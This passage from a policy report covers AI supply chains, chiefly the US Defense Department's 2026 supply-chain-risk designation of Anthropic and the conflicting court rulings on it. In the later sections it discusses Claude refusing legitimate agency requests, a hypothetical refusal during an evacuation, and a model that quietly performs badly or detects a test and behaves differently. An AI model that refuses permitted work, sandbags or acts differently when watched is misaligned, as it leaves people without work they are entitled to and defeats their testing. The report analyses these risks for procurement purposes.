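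Political decisions can interrupt chip supplies faster than war can. Within 20 months, Chinese customers lost access to the H20, regained it, were discouraged from buying it, gained access to the H200 and lost Nvidia's shipments again. None of this required an off-switch in the chips. Halting sales does less immediate harm than switching chips off, however, because those already installed keep working.

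Data centres are another point of failure. In March 2026, early in the Iran war, Amazon reported that drones had struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. Cloud companies usually keep copies of a customer's data in several buildings in the same area, far enough apart that one fire or flood will not reach them all. This gives much less protection against an enemy who can aim at each building. A commercial data centre that also handles military work may be a lawful target, which puts its civilian customers at risk too.

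### What a producer and an importer can do

A large producer state can pay for factories, insist on seeing designs and develop a substitute. China has considered requiring companies that want H200s to buy Chinese chips too, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. But chips sold under a domestic brand may still be made abroad. Huawei, China's best-known alternative to Nvidia, allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, CSIS reports. The United States also relies on Taiwan to make most of the leading GPUs it designs.

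A country that must import all its chips cannot easily end that dependence by building its own factory, because an advanced one costs more than $10 billion and needs machines and skills from several other countries. It is also unlikely to get Nvidia's design files. It can share a testing laboratory with allies and control firmware updates itself. It can also buy from two chip companies so that a defect or an embargo does not affect all its hardware, though this protects it less if TSMC makes both companies' chips.

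Stockpiles are more affordable than they sound if the aim is only to keep existing machines running. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs in which operators replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 GPUs would need

10,000 × 0.0045 × 3 = 135 spares

to survive three years without deliveries. At an assumed $30,000 each, they would cost about $4 million. Even if chips under heavier use failed ten times as often, the stockpile would be 1,350. But spares provide no extra capacity, and after three years the country would be running old chips against opponents with newer ones. It would also need spare memory, power supplies and network equipment, since a shortage of any of them can stop a server.

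Domestic hosting keeps the machines under the country's own laws and guards, so a foreign company or court cannot easily cut off access. But the machines still run the supplier's firmware, and they may all be within the enemy's range. Ukraine changed its rules shortly before the Russian invasion of 2022 so it could move government data to foreign clouds, and Russian missiles soon hit one of its data centres. Estonia keeps copies of essential state databases in Luxembourg, in a facility with protection similar to an embassy's. A small country could likewise run its military AI at home and keep encrypted copies of the models and data with an ally. It would also have to reserve GPUs there in advance, because the ally may need its own in a crisis.

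## A supplier's limits as a supply-chain risk: Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

China distrusted a foreign supplier in the dispute over the H20, but in March 2026 the US Department of Defense used its supply-chain powers against an American one, Anthropic. The company would not let the military use its Claude model for two purposes, and the department concluded that a supplier with such limits might one day make its product fail, although nobody had found a backdoor in Claude.

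### From a contract negotiation to a ban

According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 they had access to a special version, Claude Gov, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Department of Defense did not at first treat these limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million.

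That autumn Anthropic and the department began discussing Claude for GenAI.mil. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably and that Congress had not written surveillance law with AI in mind. He also offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier.

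On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that their concerns were "understandable", but gave them until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept his terms. He said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk if they refused. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply the government, to obtain Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

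The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave agencies such as the Department of Defense six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. Anthropic replied the same day in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that it supported every lawful national security use of AI apart from its two exceptions.

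Hegseth made the formal designations on March 3, under two statutes. On March 5 the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days, or until September 1, to remove Anthropic's products, and extended the ban to contractors' work for the department. This ban was much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers that they could still use Claude for anything not a direct part of a military contract.

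The department does not appear to have announced that it has stopped using Claude. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported on September 26, more than three weeks after the deadline, that removal had begun earlier in the year and was continuing.

### Two statutes and two definitions

Both statutes let the government exclude a supplier as a supply-chain risk, but they define the risk differently.

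| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 (part of FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Contracts it can affect | Those for the department's national security systems | Potentially all federal contracts |
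| Where a company sues | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Result for Anthropic | Designation unlawful (August 27) | Designation lawful (September 25) |

This report takes its wording of section 4713 from National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, a summary for contractors. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that Anthropic had to bring challenges in two courts because Congress sends challenges to some FASCSA decisions straight to the appeals court. Courts had little experience with either law. According to Lawfare, these powers had only one earlier publicly reported use, in September 2025.

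Suppose a supplier announces that its model will not choose targets for drones, trains the model to refuse, and delivers it. Under section 3252, the department has to show that the supplier is an adversary who might subvert a military system, and a company that announces the refusal in advance is unlikely to be one. Under section 4713, the supplier only has to be a "person", so the case depends on whether training a model to refuse tasks counts as manipulating it.

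"Manipulate" ordinarily means either to handle something skilfully or to control someone by deceit. Anthropic argued that Congress meant something like the second, because the word follows "sabotage" and "maliciously". A reasonable reply is that Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, which would have been unnecessary if every item already required malice.

The law's purpose supports Anthropic more clearly than its grammar does. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the appeals court relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat. Similarly, the senators who wrote Section 3252 in 2010 were worried about counterfeit parts and malicious code, and the department's 2012 instructions on it referred to foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements".

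Besides determining that the definition was met, Hegseth had to find under both statutes that excluding Anthropic was necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Under section 4713, he also made a finding of urgency, which let him act immediately.

### Whether Anthropic could change a deployed model

Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, wrote the four-page risk analysis behind the section 3252 designation. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation if the military crossed one of the company's red lines. He also wrote that the model could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data.

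Anthropic hands Claude over to the department or its main contractor, and the model's weights then stay fixed. Both dangers would be real if the military instead reached Claude through Anthropic's own servers. Anthropic's executives testified that the company cannot see what the department types, change the installed model or shut it down. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a new model, which the department and the cloud companies would test before the department decided whether to install it. According to the federal court for the Northern District of California, the government offered no evidence against any of this.

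Michael soon changed his argument. In a March 17 declaration, he said it was reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his March 24 declaration, he discussed only the risk from updates, and the government's lawyers later told the court that access to the installed model was not the department's true concern.

The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly train limits into a future model and that the department's tests might miss them. Anthropic told the appeals court that the designation was "in search of a justification", according to Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*. The change of argument suggests that nobody had checked the original claim with an engineer. Still, the later concern is technically sound, because researchers who could only question a model have failed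 to find defects that others had planted in it.

The later argument applies to every supplier of a closed model, and the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. It therefore had to argue that Anthropic could not be trusted, because the company held strong views about military AI, had defended them in the press, and might act on them in secret. Officials had no evidence that Anthropic had tried to do so. They had begun auditing the installed software for malicious changes but never claimed in court to have found any.

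The argument also confused contractual limits with the refusals Claude learns in training. For Claude Gov, the bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. An officer could have broken them without the company knowing. Claude's training, however, leads it to refuse some requests whatever the contract allows. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's legitimate requests. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the agency to fix the problem.

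A buyer therefore has to deal with the contract's terms and the model's behavior separately. A model can refuse lawful work even under a contract for "all lawful uses", so the buyer needs tests of what it refuses. It can also carry out a use that the contract prohibits, so the buyer needs logs of what people ask it to do.

### The California ruling

On August 27, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Her central finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech. Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for the government's actions. The government then had to show that it would have acted the same way without those statements.

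Officials themselves had supplied much of the evidence. In his announcement, Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael's analysis listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. The record contained no supply-chain concern about Anthropic from before the dispute became public. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

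Lin found other government actions hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act is weak evidence of a contradiction. She thought it implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, not a danger to it, but a supplier can be both, since an unreliable company does more harm when the customer depends on it. The six-month phase-out is also weak evidence, because the installed models could not change. The government's later interest in Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, is much harder to explain, because the department had said the danger lay in new models. Officials discussed working with the company on Mythos in April, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it.

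She also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no warning or chance to respond before the ban. Lin relied partly on an August ruling by the D.C. Circuit that the department should have given notice to Hesai, a company it had labelled a "Chinese military company". A chance to respond would probably have mattered, because Michael's main fear rested on a mistake about how Anthropic delivers its models, which the company's engineers could have corrected in one meeting.

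Lin held that Anthropic was not an "adversary" under Section 3252. She reasoned that the statute concerns covert acts, and Anthropic had stated its position openly. She also said that an IT supplier does not become a potential enemy by asking questions or insisting on terms. She accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but found nothing that gave officials reason to expect sabotage.

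The department had also failed to follow the required procedure. Hegseth declared that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered any. The department's regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Hegseth ordered the designation on a Friday, Michael finished his analysis on Monday, and Hegseth signed on Tuesday.

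Lin set aside the designation and ruled against Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The government had already conceded that no law let Hegseth bar contractors from all business with Anthropic. Lin's ruling does not require the department to buy Claude or keep using it. Anthropic lost its separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

### The appeals court's ruling

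The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic from the start, refusing on April 8 to suspend the section 4713 designation while it heard the case. In the order, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of the military's AI supply during a war.

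A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

Katsas read "manipulate" broadly. In his reading, Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by deliberately training it to refuse certain tasks. According to ETV Bharat, he wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reported that Katsas considered such manipulation a "certainty" because Anthropic openly restricts what Claude will do.

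The government's retreat on access to installed models did not change the result. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court thought it was enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates. The court also cited instances of Claude refusing government requests, although Anthropic had since resolved them. It rejected the company's free-speech and due-process claims, and its objection that Hegseth had other reasonable options.

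The two courts agree more about the statutes than their results suggest. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling because section 3252, unlike section 4713, is limited to an adversary. Their conclusions about free speech are harder to reconcile. Hegseth issued both designations at the same time after the same dispute, but only one court found unlawful retaliation. This may be partly because Lin was also judging Trump's order and the contractor boycott, which were harsher and came with more open hostility.

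At the hearing in May, Henderson had said she saw no evidence of maliciousness and called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department", Law&Crime reported. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a law-school database entry, summarises her dissent as arguing that Anthropic did fall within the definition of a supply-chain risk. "Did" is probably a mistake for "did not", since the argument as summarised contradicts her remarks and would be a strange reason to vote against the designation.

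On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. They had apparently not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that they would probably agree to rehear it. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

In California, the government appealed Lin's March preliminary injunction, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reports that her final ruling led to a permanent injunction and no further action, so the government may not have appealed it. For now, the section 4713 designation stands, and military contractors have to keep Claude out of their work for the department.

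### A tool that works when ordered

The department has a good reason to object to refusals. Suppose a headquarters uses a model to plan an evacuation under missile fire, and the model refuses to identify which roads the enemy can hit because the request looks like targeting. If a staff officer refused, a colleague could take over. But every copy of the model has the same weights, so the same request may be refused at every headquarters at once.

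Michael made a more specific complaint. He said that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, it was a poor offer, because a commander cannot wait for a company to answer a call. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic asked for any role in operations beyond its usage policy, and Michael's own account concerns exceptions to that policy.

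The other incident involved the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January, according to RedState, which relies on media reports that Anthropic placed in the record. Michael said that an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in the operation while talking to a software contractor. The record does not show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job or that it should. Amodei later told the department that the company had no objection.

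Joel Thayer of AFPI, a conservative think tank that supported the government in the appeals court, argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but cannot expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". He is right that the military should not build an operation around a tool if the supplier may object to the operation. But this is a reason to buy a different tool, and Anthropic had offered to help with the change. *D.C. Circuit Review*, on the administrative law blog Notice & Comment, observes that the department did not wind down the relationship through ordinary procurement.

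The government's lawyers replied that if the department merely stopped buying Claude, a contractor could still use it inside another product, such as a logistics tool. Lin answered that Michael had not mentioned this problem in his analysis, and that ordinary rules already restrict subcontracts with companies the government has barred. The department could also require contractors to disclose every model in a product and get approval for each, which would keep Claude out of a weapons programme without calling Anthropic a security risk.

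### How far "manipulate" reaches

Every major language model is trained to refuse some requests. A developer that trains its model not to help make nerve gas or reveal people's home addresses has deliberately restricted how the product works. The majority's reasoning also seems to apply to products other than AI. For example, a drone maker may write software that keeps its drones away from airports, which would prevent the army from flying one there.

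Katsas included a possible limit when he wrote that the department reasonably feared losing functions that it "deems contractually authorized and necessary". Read narrowly, this would protect a supplier whose model refused only what the contract prohibited. But "deems" leaves much of that judgment to the department, and the parties in this case were arguing about what the contract should authorise.

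The other statutory conditions still apply, so the secretary would have to find that excluding the drone maker was necessary for national security. But courts usually defer to the executive on such findings. At the May hearing, Katsas and Rao suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's lack of trust in the supplier might be enough, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao called the model "a fundamental black box". Since that is true of every large model, the government would be choosing which supplier to exclude based almost entirely on trust.

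*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the computer industry association CCIA, warns that the ruling widens what counts as a risk and leaves contractors uncertain. CCIA had backed Anthropic in the case, as had former service secretaries, civil liberties groups, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. The court received 15 outside briefs for Anthropic and one, from Thayer, for the government. These briefs show that the concern extends to Anthropic's competitors, though they do not make the ruling wrong.

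The ruling may also discourage suppliers from being open about their limits. The department says it fears limits it does not know about, yet it excluded a company that had put its limits in writing. A supplier that trains its model to refuse the same tasks without disclosing this is less likely to be designated a supply-chain risk. Rivals that have accepted "all lawful uses" could still deliver a model that refuses some of them, perhaps unintentionally.

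### Less drastic demands

Both statutes required Hegseth to consider less intrusive measures. Several were available and would have addressed most of the department's stated concerns.

The simplest option is to require the supplier to list each kind of request it has trained the model to decline, with examples, and to correct any other refusal within an agreed time. A commander who read that Claude would not direct autonomous weapons could plan to use something else. The department could also reject the model if the list was too long. The list would be worthless if the supplier lied, so someone would have to test the model against it.

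An acceptance test would run each new version of the model on a set of real tasks and compare it with the current version. If the current version declined 12 of 1,000 legitimate requests and the new one declined 40, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. The department would then keep the current version until the supplier had explained the refusals or removed them.

Such a test is better at finding a supplier's secret moral limit than a spy's backdoor. A spy can choose any trigger, such as a meaningless phrase that no tester will type. A company that wants to prevent autonomous warfare needs its model to refuse requests for it, so testers know what to try. They could have the model direct simulated drones in many ways and check whether it declines or quietly performs badly. Some tests would have to resemble real work very closely, because a model might detect the simulation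 and behave differently.

The department already controlled updates. Anthropic could not install a new model on military systems, and the department could have kept using the model it had tested and refused every later version. This would have fully addressed the fear of hidden limits in future models for as long as the old model was good enough, but the military would have fallen behind within months. The record that Lin reviewed contains no explanation of why this was not an acceptable way to manage the risk, at least until a replacement was ready.

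A second supplier helps when a model refuses without warning, because the user can send the request to another model. Suppose each of two models wrongly refuses 2 percent of requests, or 200 out of 10,000. If their refusals were unrelated, the second model would refuse only 4 of the 200 requests the first refused. But developers train their models in similar ways, so the refusals may overlap more than that. If the second model refused half of what the first refused, 100 requests would still go unanswered. The department can measure the overlap by giving both models the same tasks, and should choose a pair that rarely refuses the same ones.

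None of these measures would have made Claude available for autonomous warfare or mass surveillance, so if the department wanted a model for those purposes, it had to buy one from another supplier. But a supplier that refuses two uses can still be suitable for many others.

### What it took to remove Claude

The more deeply an agency had built Claude into its work, the harder it was to stop using it. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal staffing, blocked access as soon as Trump gave his order. The Treasury had no Anthropic models left by the end of the following week. Switching off a chatbot is mainly a nuisance for an office that uses it to draft and summarise documents.

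The Department of Defense gave itself six months to remove Claude, which was running inside other companies' products, including the Maven Smart System. The war with Iran began the day after Hegseth's announcement, so the military started the war using a model it had just decided to remove. A version of xAI's Grok later worked in Maven, so replacement was possible. The department does not appear to have published what the change cost or whether Grok did the work as well as Claude.

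Contractors had less time to prepare and less information. Trade associations told the California court that companies had ended contracts, frozen partnerships and begun to re-engineer products for the government. They also had no clear guidance on work that Claude had already helped to produce. If engineers had used it to write part of a radar display's code, for example, they did not know whether they had to rewrite that part. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for a non-defence contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

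Anthropic told the court that a lasting ban could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars and that more than 100 business customers had contacted it with worries about the designation, though a company in a lawsuit has reason to make its losses sound large. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue kept growing in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was already protecting the company.

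Much of the work of switching to another model is testing. Suppose a contractor has 40 functions that depend on Claude, such as summarising maintenance reports or translating radio messages. If an engineer needs three days per function to adapt the instructions to a new model and four to check the results, switching takes 280 working days. If the contractor had kept test cases for every function and written the software to accept any model, each function might take two days, for a total of 80. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why a buyer should ask about replacement before signing.

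A contract could require the supplier of a finished tool to demonstrate it running on a second model before the department accepts it, and to repeat the demonstration every year. Each demonstration would show which functions fail, which get worse and how long the switch takes. Someone would have to pay to license and secure a model that may go unused. The second model may also be less accurate at some tasks, and users would need to know which ones. If the department had run such a demonstration in 2025, Hegseth would have known which military tools could not yet work without Claude before he set his deadline.
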